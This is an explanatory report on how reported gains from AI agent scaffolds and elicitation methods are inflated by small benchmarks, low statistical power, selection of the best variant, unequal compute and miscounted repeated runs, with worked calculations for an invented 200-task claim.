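# How far reported gains from AI agent scaffolds and elicitation methods are inflated, and how to correct them

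## What a reported scaffold gain is, and how it can be inflated

A scaffold is the software around an AI language model that gives the model tools, prompts, memory and a loop in which to act. Developers build scaffolds to get more work out of a model without training a new one. They usually support a new scaffold by reporting a gain, which is the increase in the percentage of tasks the model solves on a standard test when it uses the scaffold. Companies use reported gains to choose products, and forecasters use them to judge what AI systems will soon be able to do. But these gains are estimates based on a limited set of tasks, the people who produce them usually hope they will be high, and several separate mechanisms inflate them.

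### Models, scaffolds and benchmarks

On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or look up a web page. A scaffold, or "harness", makes this possible. It sends the model the task and instructions, finds a command in the model's reply, runs it and sends back the result. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers, which are the code that finds the command in the reply. Small decisions in any of these parts can change a score. For example, if a model writes a command with a stray comma, a strict parser records a failure, while a lenient one repairs the command and lets the model continue.

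Zhu and colleagues note that most current agent systems use some version of ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and repeats. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave a model commands to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. Between commands, the model writes short notes about what to look for next, which they call thoughts. They also put a few worked examples into the prompt. One asks which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women. The agent searches for Arthur's Magazine, and the scaffold returns a sentence that dates it to 1844–1846. The agent then searches for First for Women, gets the year 1989, compares the two years and finishes with "Arthur's Magazine".

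Elicitation is any effort to get better performance from a given model without training a new one from scratch. Its forms include scaffolding, rewording the prompt, and letting the model try several times.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores the agent's performance on it. For programming tasks, the grader often just runs software tests on the agent's code. A run is one complete attempt at every task. Models behave differently between attempts, so careful testers average several runs to estimate pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a task.

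The resulting score depends on both the model and the scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the scaffold changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the difference was up to 15%. Scaffolds therefore do affect scores, but it is uncertain how much any particular one adds.

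### What a gain estimates

A gain is the difference in score, in percentage points, between a model with the method and the same model with a baseline, usually a simpler scaffold or a plain prompt. Whether there is any gain can depend on the baseline. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. With ReAct, their model answered 27.4% correctly, 1.7 points more than with the same scaffold without the written thoughts. But it scored 2.0 points lower than when it reasoned step by step without access to Wikipedia, and 6.0 points lower than when it reasoned that way 21 times and gave the most common answer.

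Nobody needs an agent to solve the benchmark's own tasks, since their makers already have the answers. What a reader wants to know is how much the method would help on fresh tasks of the same kind. Call that the true gain: the model's chance of success with the method minus its chance with a fair baseline, averaged over all such tasks. A test on a few hundred tasks then yields

reported gain = true gain + error.

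If the testers fixed both systems before they saw any scores, and the baseline is fair, the error averages out to zero over many such tests. This is no longer true once they have used the same tasks to build or choose the system. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions that people then tend to confuse. The retrospective question is which candidate looked best on the tasks that guided the search. The operational question is how well the resulting system would do on new tasks, on average, if somebody repeated the whole search. The answers differ only after a search, and users then need the answer to the operational question to know what performance to expect.

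Inflation is the amount by which reported gains exceed, on average, the gain that fresh tasks and a fair baseline would show. A particular 6-point gain may be too low even in a literature where most gains are too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, instead define inflation for a single system, as its score on the tasks used for selection minus its accuracy on held-out tasks. By their definition, a gain is overstated by the final system's inflation minus the starting system's. Equal inflation on both sides would cancel, but a baseline that nobody tuned has none on average, so the tuned system's entire inflation is added to the reported gain.

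"Tasks of the same kind" also needs a careful definition. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test tasks, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Such a gain can be real on more AlfWorld tasks, but it gives little reason to expect the same help on a task for which nobody has written a matching example.

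### Sources of inflation

Every score depends partly on chance, through the particular tasks on the benchmark and the randomness of the agent. This noise lowers measured gains as often as it raises them, but it inflates reported gains when results are selected before readers see them, as when researchers publish, or journals accept, mainly the differences that look significant. Hu and Tang work out a simple case that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a change to a scaffold really lowers its score by 2 points, and the standard error of the test (the typical distance between its estimate and the truth) is also 2 points. About one time in six, the test will show an improvement anyway. Someone who keeps only those results will see an average gain of about 1 point, which is about 3 points too high. Selection inflates gains more when a test has low power, meaning little chance of finding a real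 gain of the size in question.

Testers who run each task several times can underestimate the margin of error. If they make five attempts at each of 200 tasks and treat the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 different tasks, they ignore the fact that attempts at the same task share its difficulty. More runs average out the agent's randomness, but not the luck of which tasks are on the benchmark. When the margin is too small, testers can mistake chance differences for real ones. Many testers give no margin at all. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that many benchmarks report a single run per agent without confidence intervals or standard errors.

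Selecting the best result inflates a reported gain even when every measurement is sound. If a team scores several prompts or scaffolds on the same tasks and reports the highest score, that score probably owes something to luck. How much depends heavily on the number of tasks. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang let models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored better. With 16 tasks guiding the choice, the final scores exceeded accuracy on held-back tasks by 13 to 20 points; with 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points. A score is legitimate, however, when the method itself makes several attempts and picks one without knowing the right answer, although this takes more computation.

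Giving a scaffold more compute than the baseline can also inflate its reported gain, because a language model that may try five times, or think for five times as long, often does better without any clever design. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which an AI system revises a scaffold over several rounds. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and gave rival methods the same budget. The starting scaffold averaged 68.2% across three models. When each model made five attempts and chose the one it judged best, the average rose to 72.3%. The revised scaffold averaged 67.4%. With 89 tasks and two runs, these gaps are uncertain, but they give no sign that revising the scaffold worked better than making several attempts.

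The same study also found a large gain that remained when budgets were equal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, letting the agent revise its own scaffold as it played raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent was adapting to each game, so the result does not show that a revised scaffold would help on other games. It is still a good reason not to dismiss all scaffold gains.

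Testers can also make the opposite error, under-elicitation, where a test shows less than the model can do. A badly configured baseline understates the model and inflates the gain of whatever the testers compare with it.

### The winner's curse and the replication crisis

The selection problem is known as the "winner's curse", a term that, according to AAPG Explorer, first appeared in "Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations", a 1971 article by three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract, and none knows how much oil it holds. Their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is probably too high. A later mathematical model, in *On Competitive Bidding*, supported the engineers' hypothesis and showed that it holds much more generally. Thaler (1988) suggested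 demonstrating the effect by auctioning a jar of coins to a class of students. The average bid will very probably be below the value of the coins, and the winning bid above it.

On a leaderboard, a public ranking of AI systems by score, the entries take the place of the bids. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that such luck added about 0.9 points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, where an entry can be a model together with its scaffold. That is small compared with the figures from Hu and Tang's 16-task loops, but larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the record score in 2025.

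The other warning comes from psychology. From the 2010s onwards, researchers repeated many published experiments and often found much weaker effects than the originals, or none. Because samples were small and significant results were more likely to be published, many published findings were due in large part to chance. Few of the original researchers had made anything up, and scaffold gains can also be inflated without dishonesty.

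### An invented claim, and how to check it

Suppose a team publishes a new scaffold that raises a model's score from 40% to 46% on a benchmark of 200 tasks. Averaged over five runs each, the model solved 80 tasks with the baseline and 92 with the scaffold, a gain of 6 percentage points, or 12 tasks. The team could also call this a 15% relative improvement. The team had scored eight variants of the scaffold on these same 200 tasks and published the best one. That variant used several times as many tokens as the baseline. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and they determine most of the cost of running it.

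The claim is invented, but real papers often give less information. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of AI systems that their makers describe as self-improving. Only 51% gave any measure of uncertainty for the main result, and 37% compared it with a baseline on a matched budget. They counted 60% as testing on tasks that had played no part in selection, but this is probably too high, because an AI assistant did the first pass of the coding, and the share was 45% in a random sample that humans also coded. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the eight agent benchmark papers it audited reported what it cost to run the models.

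Checking a claim like the invented one takes nine steps, and a missing fact limits what a reader can do at each of them.

| Step | What it needs from the paper |
| --- | --- |
| Work out the smallest gain the test could detect | The number of tasks and both scores, ideally with results for each task |
| Count repeated runs correctly | The number of runs, and how the team calculated its margin of error |
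| Find out how many results the reported one was chosen from | Every variant, prompt and setting the team tried, and the tasks it used to choose |
| Correct the score of the selected winner | The scores of the losing variants, or at least their number and spread |
| Compare against a baseline given the same compute | Tokens, money and attempts for both systems |
| Rerun the claim on new tasks and models | Working code, full prompts and exact model versions |
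| Vary every defensible choice | The grading rules, time limits, exclusions and other settings |
| Check for under-elicitation | The baseline's configuration, and records of how its attempts failed |
| Use the corrected gain in a capability forecast | The kind of tasks, the models and the dates to which the gain applies |

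## Work out the smallest gain the test could detect

On a benchmark with few tasks, chance can hide a small real gain from a scaffold or make it look several times larger. The first check on a reported gain is therefore to work out the smallest gain the test could reliably distinguish from chance. A reader can usually estimate this from the number of tasks and the two scores, with one assumption.

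### The standard error of a paired comparison

Most tests of a scaffold run the model on the same tasks with the scaffold and with a baseline, which statisticians call a paired comparison. Each task counts as +1 if the model solved it only with the scaffold, −1 if it solved it only with the baseline, and 0 if the result was the same with both. The gain is the average of these numbers.

Suppose the two systems in the invented claim get different results on 20% of the 200 tasks, which is 40 tasks. The model solved 12 more tasks with the scaffold than without it, so it must have solved 26 of those 40 only with the scaffold and 14 only without it.

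The standard error depends on how much these numbers vary from task to task. The square of both +1 and −1 is 1, so the average of the squares is simply the share of tasks on which the systems differ. Subtracting the square of the gain from this share gives the variance. Dividing by the number of tasks and taking the square root then gives

standard error = √((share of tasks that differ − gain²) / number of tasks).

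For the invented claim, this is √((0.20 − 0.06²) / 200) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. The calculation treats each system as if it were run once. Averaging over five runs can lower the figure, as the next section explains.

A score needs a standard error even if the system always gives the same answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. This result is not reliable evidence that the second model is better, because another 100 questions of the same kind could easily have put the first ahead.

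Ignoring the pairing and combining the errors of the two scores as if they came from different tasks would give 4.9 points instead of 3.1. The paired figure is lower because both systems tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. If a benchmark has many easy tasks, both scores rise together and the gain changes little. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends the paired calculation where practicable. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the two calculations on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired calculation typically required about twice as many questions to detect the same difference. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis.

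The standard error depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of tasks differ. It would be 2.2 points if 10% differed and 3.8 if 30% did. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) audited systems that answer questions about long videos and found that some changes to them altered whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from such a change was stronger evidence than a 3.5-point gain from a change that affected more answers.

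When a paper does not publish results for each task, you can check the guess against Wang's measurements. Wang compared pairs of systems on many benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired standard error was usually close to √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the score of one system and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 40% on 200 tasks, this gives 3.5 points, which means the systems differ on about 24% of tasks. The assumed 20% is therefore slightly low, which favors the invented claim, although two scaffolds around the same model may differ on fewer tasks than two unrelated systems.

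The formula also assumes that tasks are drawn independently, but many benchmarks draw them in groups. Qiu (2026) points out in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* that all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. Qiu drew many samples of 40 tasks from published results. A typical score varied by 7.1 points between samples drawn at random from the whole benchmark, and by 9.0 points when each sample came from only two repositories, about as much as with 26 tasks drawn from the whole benchmark. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. These figures are for single scores, but testers can correct gains the same way by allowing for groups in the task-by-task differences.

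### From the standard error to the minimum detectable gain

By convention, researchers call a gain statistically significant if a method with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. The gain must therefore be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 6.1 points for the invented claim. The reported gain of 6 points just misses this threshold. Its 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true gain in 95% of such tests, runs from about 0 to 12 points.

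Power is the chance that a test finds a true gain of a given size significant. If the true gain equals the significance threshold, power is only about 50%, because half of all estimates will fall below the threshold. For 80% power, the usual target, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 standard errors in total. This is the minimum detectable gain. The table gives it for three benchmark sizes, again with a measured gain of 6 points and systems that differ on 20% of tasks.

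| Number of tasks | Standard error | Smallest significant gain | Minimum detectable gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 (Terminal-Bench) | 4.7 points | 9.2 points | 13.2 points |
| 200 (the invented claim) | 3.1 points | 6.1 points | 8.8 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |

Halving the minimum detectable gain takes about four times as many tasks. On the same assumptions, a test needs about 430 tasks to detect a true gain of 6 points with 80% power, and about 1,700 to detect one of 3 points. Miller's best-known example gives a lower figure, 969 questions for a 3-point difference, because Miller assumes each question has a score between 0 and 1 and the model's answers have no randomness. Miller concluded that new benchmarks should contain at least 1,000 questions.

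Readers who use an online calculator for this should check which quantity it returns. In Kotawala's example, two models score 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.30. The test needs 1,028 questions to compare them. Three of five common formulas and tools are for unpaired data and return a figure that covers only one model's variance. Adjusting that figure for the correlation in the obvious way gives 515 questions, about half the number needed.

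A reported gain below the minimum detectable gain may still be real. If the true gain in the invented claim were 6 points, the test would find it significant about 48% of the time. The true gain assumed in this calculation should come from a source other than the reported gain, such as the typical size of earlier improvements, and it is best to try several values. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains that power calculated from the reported gain only restates the significance result. If luck has inflated the reported gain, it has inflated the calculated power too.

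### Why low power inflates published gains

Low power inflates reported gains when people publish or notice only the significant results, because an estimate from a small test has to be large to be significant. Without that selection, low power does not bias the estimates, since chance lowers them as often as it raises them.

Suppose the true gain is 3 points. Many papers claim gains of about this size, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) warns that they may be noise. If many teams ran the same 200-task test, about 16% of them would get a significant result. Those significant gains would all be above 6 points, more than twice the true gain, and would average about 8 points. The other 84% of tests would average about 2 points. The average across all the tests would be 3 points, but a reader who saw only the significant results would put the gain at about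 8.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. In this example it is about 2.6. The next table repeats the calculation for other true gains on the same 200 tasks.

| True gain | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 6% | 7.5 points | 7.5 |
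| 3 points | 16% | 7.8 points | 2.6 |
| 6 points | 48% | 8.6 points | 1.4 |
| 9 points | 83% | 10.0 points | 1.1 |

The average significant estimate barely changes as the true gain rises from 1 point to 6. Significant results are about eight times as common when the true gain is 6 points as when it is 1, but a reader who sees only one published gain of 8 points cannot tell from its size whether the true gain is 1 point or 6.

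Larger benchmarks reduce the problem but don't remove it. With 500 tasks, the test would have about 32% power to detect a true gain of 3 points, and the significant estimates would average about 5 points. With 89 tasks, it would have about 10% power, and the significant estimates would average about 11 points.

Gelman and Carlin's example has a standard error close to that of the invented claim. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child, a statistically significant result with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on the sex ratio at birth had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant estimate from this study would be about eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong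 direction. The sample was far too small to measure an effect of that size, even though it was not small by the standards of psychology.

Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, call focusing only on significant results the "significance filter". They proved that the relative overestimate falls as power rises, and that when power is below 50%, the usual confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should. For a true gain of 3 points on 200 tasks, only about 83% of the 95% intervals from significant results would contain the true value.

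A stricter threshold makes the overestimate worse, as *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out. If journals required significance at the 1% level in this example, the published gains would average more than 9 points, although fewer useless methods would pass the test.

A small test produces noisy estimates, and a result that reaches significance in one often does so because of the noise. Treating such a result as especially strong because the test was weak is a mistake that *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) describes as the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy, a name from Loken and Gelman.

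In AI research the filter is often looser than this. A team may publish just because its scaffold beat the baseline, as in Hu and Tang's example. A true gain of 3 points would then appear as about 4 on average, which is a milder exaggeration. But a scaffold with no effect would also beat the baseline about half the time, and when it did, its average gain would appear to be 2.5 points.

The strength of either filter is hard to measure. One common sign of filtering is that smaller studies report larger effects. Card and colleagues looked for this pattern in 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which people rated the output of language systems. They found a slight tendency toward it, which was not statistically significant.

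The exaggeration ratio has critics. In *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022), the philosopher Deborah Mayo accepts that an estimate exaggerates if good evidence shows that the true value is lower, but she objects that this conclusion comes from the other evidence and not from the power of the test. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman later described these calculations as mainly of "rhetorical value", and not as a method he would use in practice, although the 2014 article had recommended them more forcefully. Both points limit how readers can use the ratio. It can show that a test was too weak to trust, but it cannot correct a reported gain, because it requires a guess at the true one.

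### How much power published tests have

Card and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in language research in 2020 with a study of GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests on which researchers often claimed new records. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power. The smallest test, WNLI, had 147 examples and a minimum detectable gain of about 5.3 points, but papers that claimed improvements on it reported an average gain of 1.7 points. On the five largest GLUE tests in their analysis, each with at least 3,000 examples, the average claimed improvement exceeded the minimum detectable gain.

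Many agent benchmarks are closer in size to WNLI than to those larger tests. But scaffold gains can be much bigger than the improvements on GLUE, and a true gain of 15 points would be easy to detect on most agent benchmarks. Claims of a gain of a few points on a few hundred tasks are more doubtful.

Miller's 2024 article turned the general advice into formulas for testing language models. Miller treats the questions on a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unwritten set, and recommends that papers report the number of questions and the standard error of each score. For comparisons of two models, Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of results. Readers would then not have to guess the share of tasks on which the systems differ.

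Most papers do not do this. Madaan, Singh and colleagues observed in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) that leaderboards and the papers accompanying major models seldom report statistical significance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The difference between this figure and the 51% in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's audit is not evidence of a trend, because that audit covered papers that test systems and counted any measure of uncertainty.

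Even very large benchmarks cannot separate systems whose scores are close together. Kotawala counted a difference as resolved if it was at least 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten failed this standard. Accounting for questions on the same subject raised that number to 6. On another leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons failed. The invented claim is also unresolved by this standard, because it has 200 tasks and would need about 430. The standard is stricter than statistical significance, and failing it does not mean that two systems are equally good.

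### When the benchmark is very small

The calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped curve. Miller considers this approach adequate for any benchmark with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that it fails on the small, specialised benchmarks that are becoming more common, and usually makes the margin of error too small. On a 20-question test, for example, a model that gets everything right receives a margin of zero, as if its true score were certain to be 100%.

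Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small benchmarks with known true scores. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the formula works worst near those extremes, so the shortfall is probably smaller for a score of 40%. For single scores, they recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for percentages, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a neutral assumption about the score and updates it with the results. For small paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods performed well.

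Bowyer and colleagues do accept that the usual formulas work when their assumptions hold, and they deliberately avoid naming an exact number of questions at which the formulas become safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks. In a paired comparison, the usual formulas are riskier than the number of tasks suggests, because only the tasks on which the systems differ show which one is better. The invented claim has 200 tasks, but the systems differ on only 40 of them. At the same rate, they would differ on about 18 tasks in an 89-task benchmark.

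An exact test doesn't use the bell curve. If the scaffold made no difference, each of the 40 tasks would be equally likely to favour either system. The chance that 40 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 is about 8%, compared with 5.6% from the bell curve. The invented gain doesn't meet the 5% threshold under either method.

On smaller benchmarks, the exact test also limits which gains can be significant. If only five tasks change and all of them favour the scaffold, a split that uneven would still occur by chance 6% of the time, so a significant result needs at least six. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compared language-model agents on 60 tasks per benchmark, points out that six tasks there amount to 10 percentage points. A method that truly fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would have reached significance only about 7.9% of the time. Detecting it with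 80% power would have required 157 tasks.

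## Count repeated runs correctly

In the invented claim, the team ran each system five times and averaged the results, but the standard error of 3.1 points assumes a single run of each. Averaging makes the estimate more precise, by an amount that depends on where the noise comes from.

### Splitting the variance

Part of the variance of a gain comes from differences between tasks, because a scaffold may help a lot on some, do nothing on others and do harm on a few. The rest is run variance, which arises because the same system can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. As Miller shows, the two parts add up, and averaging K runs divides only the run variance by K:

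standard error = √((between-task variance + run variance / K) / number of tasks).

With one run of each system, the total variance per task in the invented claim is 0.20 − 0.06², or 0.196. Suppose half of this (0.098) is variance between tasks and half is variance between runs of the same task. Five runs of each system then lower the standard error from 3.1 to 2.4 points. Even unlimited runs could not lower it below 2.2 points, because more runs don't reduce the variance between tasks.

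With a standard error of 2.4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gain runs from about 1 to 11 points. The gain is now statistically significant, although this still doesn't account for the team picking the best of eight variants.

The formula assumes both systems had the same number of runs. If the team had run the scaffold five times but the baseline only once, and both were equally noisy, the standard error would be 2.8 points. Readers should therefore check the baseline's run count too.

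### Why 1,000 attempts are not 1,000 tasks

Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the five runs of 200 tasks provide less information than 1,000 different tasks would. Treating them as 1,000 different tasks gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too small and makes the gain look more than four standard errors from zero.

The design effect measures how much this matters:

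design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × the correlation within a task.

The correlation between runs of the same task equals the between-task share of the variance, which is 0.5 here. With five runs per task, the design effect is 3, so the 1,000 attempts give as much information as about 333 independent ones. A standard error that treats all 1,000 as independent is too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

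It is easy to treat repeated attempts as independent by mistake. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* recommends a formula that does this by dividing by the total number of attempts, but a few pages later it gives one that separates the two kinds of variance. In the paper's example of 100 tasks with four attempts each, the first formula would produce an interval about half as wide as the second.

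Resampling whole tasks corrects this. A computer draws 200 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates the gain from all of both systems' attempts at those tasks. It does this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the gains estimates the standard error. A simpler method is to average each system's runs on each task and apply the usual paired formula to the 200 pairs of averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes paired errors that account for multiple attempts. None of these methods corrects for a problem that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server.

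If the reader cares only about these 200 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the standard error comes from run variance alone, which gives 1.0 point. The figure of 1.4 is therefore too small for a claim about new tasks and too large for a claim about this benchmark. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both errors by running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Intervals that treated all attempts as independent were typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking could not be separated statistically.

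### How strongly attempts at the same task agree

When a single system is scored, repeated runs of the same task are often highly correlated. Zhou and colleagues found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Running each problem an unlimited number of times instead of once would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. They used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's choice of each token fairly predictable, and a higher temperature would probably have lowered the correlation.

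Agents can be less consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, with 64 attempts per question. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent attempted each of 32 scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

Run noise usually makes up a larger share of the variance in a comparison of two systems than in one system's score. Pairing cancels the difficulty the systems share, but each system still adds its own run noise. Suppose each system's scores have a within-task correlation of 0.74. Run noise then makes up half the variance of the gain if the systems' true chances of success have a correlation of about 0.66 across tasks, and more than half if that correlation is higher.

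Wang found that in paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. One example compared the SWE-bench Verified scores of two versions of a model trained from the same starting point. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from run noise. Averaging results over five successive stages of training raised the difference between the versions from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. The even split in the invented claim may therefore be pessimistic, but a scaffold that changes how a model works could affect tasks more unevenly than extra training does.

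The next table shows the standard error of the invented claim for three possible splits.

| Between-task share of the variance | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs | 1,000 attempts treated as independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 3.1 points | 2.4 points | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 75% | 3.1 points | 2.8 points | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |

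A single run of each system cannot reveal the split. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs to estimate it.

Some statistical models handle repeated attempts by giving each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, then treating the attempts as independent, with a fixed chance of success set by those two values. Real results often vary more than this predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found strong signs of it on a mathematics competition and on a benchmark for agents that use tools. Allowing for it barely changed the ranking of agents, but standard approaches had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of finding real security flaws in software, also reports that repeated attempts agreed more than such a model allows. One possible reason is that an agent has a blind spot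 for a particular task that its general ability doesn't reveal. Resampling whole tasks avoids the problem because it doesn't assume how much attempts at the same task agree.

### The KTH study of run noise

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much an agent's score varies across repeated runs on the same tasks. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for software work) and Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, a minimal one the researchers wrote called nano-agent and a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. They tested every combination at the model's recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which made 12 configurations. Running each configuration ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified produced 60,000 trajectories, or records of complete attempts.

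The gap between the lowest and highest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. With that much noise, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about one time in three.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation between runs. The widest spread in the study, from 60.6% to 66.6%, came from Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature 0. At that setting, a model always chooses the most probable token, but small rounding differences from how the hardware groups and orders its calculations occasionally change which token that is.

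One changed token can alter the rest of a run. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to make a component of the web framework Django easier to use in a loop. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. The first run then set out to search for the component and looked in a single file, while the second set out to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The first put its change in the wrong place and failed, and the second succeeded.

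Lowering the temperature can also change what a test measures. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% in nano-agent at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this can turn variance between runs into variance between tasks. For example, a model that answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would, at temperature 0, always get the first right and the second wrong. More runs would have averaged out the original randomness, but they can't reduce this new difference between the questions.

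Some differences between scaffolds in the study are also much too large to be explained by variation between runs. At the recommended temperature, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, scoring 23.9% there and 16.4% in nano-agent.

Run noise can also look like the effect of a prompt. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts and 100 answers to each. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, and differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and differences between answers explained 34%. Someone who compared the number of ideas using one answer per prompt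 could easily mistake this noise for an effect of the prompt. The study used only one creative task, so these percentages may not apply to agents.

### How many leaderboard ranks are separable

Terminal-Bench 2.0 required at least five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. A reanalysis of its public leaderboard, which resampled whole tasks, could separate only one of the 25 pairs of neighbouring entries. Entries ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Treating the attempts as independent made the intervals about half as wide. The design effect predicts a similar error. The correlation between attempts at the same task was between 0.5 and 0.8, so with five attempts per task, intervals that assume independence should be too narrow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

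Version 2.1 has since fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026), so the individual ranks are out of date. But the new version has no more tasks than the old one, and its published margins are still narrow, with the top entry listed at 83.4% ± 2.2. Wang notes that the benchmark's developers based their confidence intervals on run noise alone, and that would give a margin of about 2.2 points. Allowing for the choice of tasks as well, using the correlations from the reanalysis, would widen the margin to 6 or 7 points.

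Two entries that are not significantly different may still differ in ability. Suppose one entry scores 1 point higher than another on 89 tasks, with five attempts at each task and the same assumptions as in the invented claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +8 points, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a large one. To show that two systems are practically equal, testers must choose the largest difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

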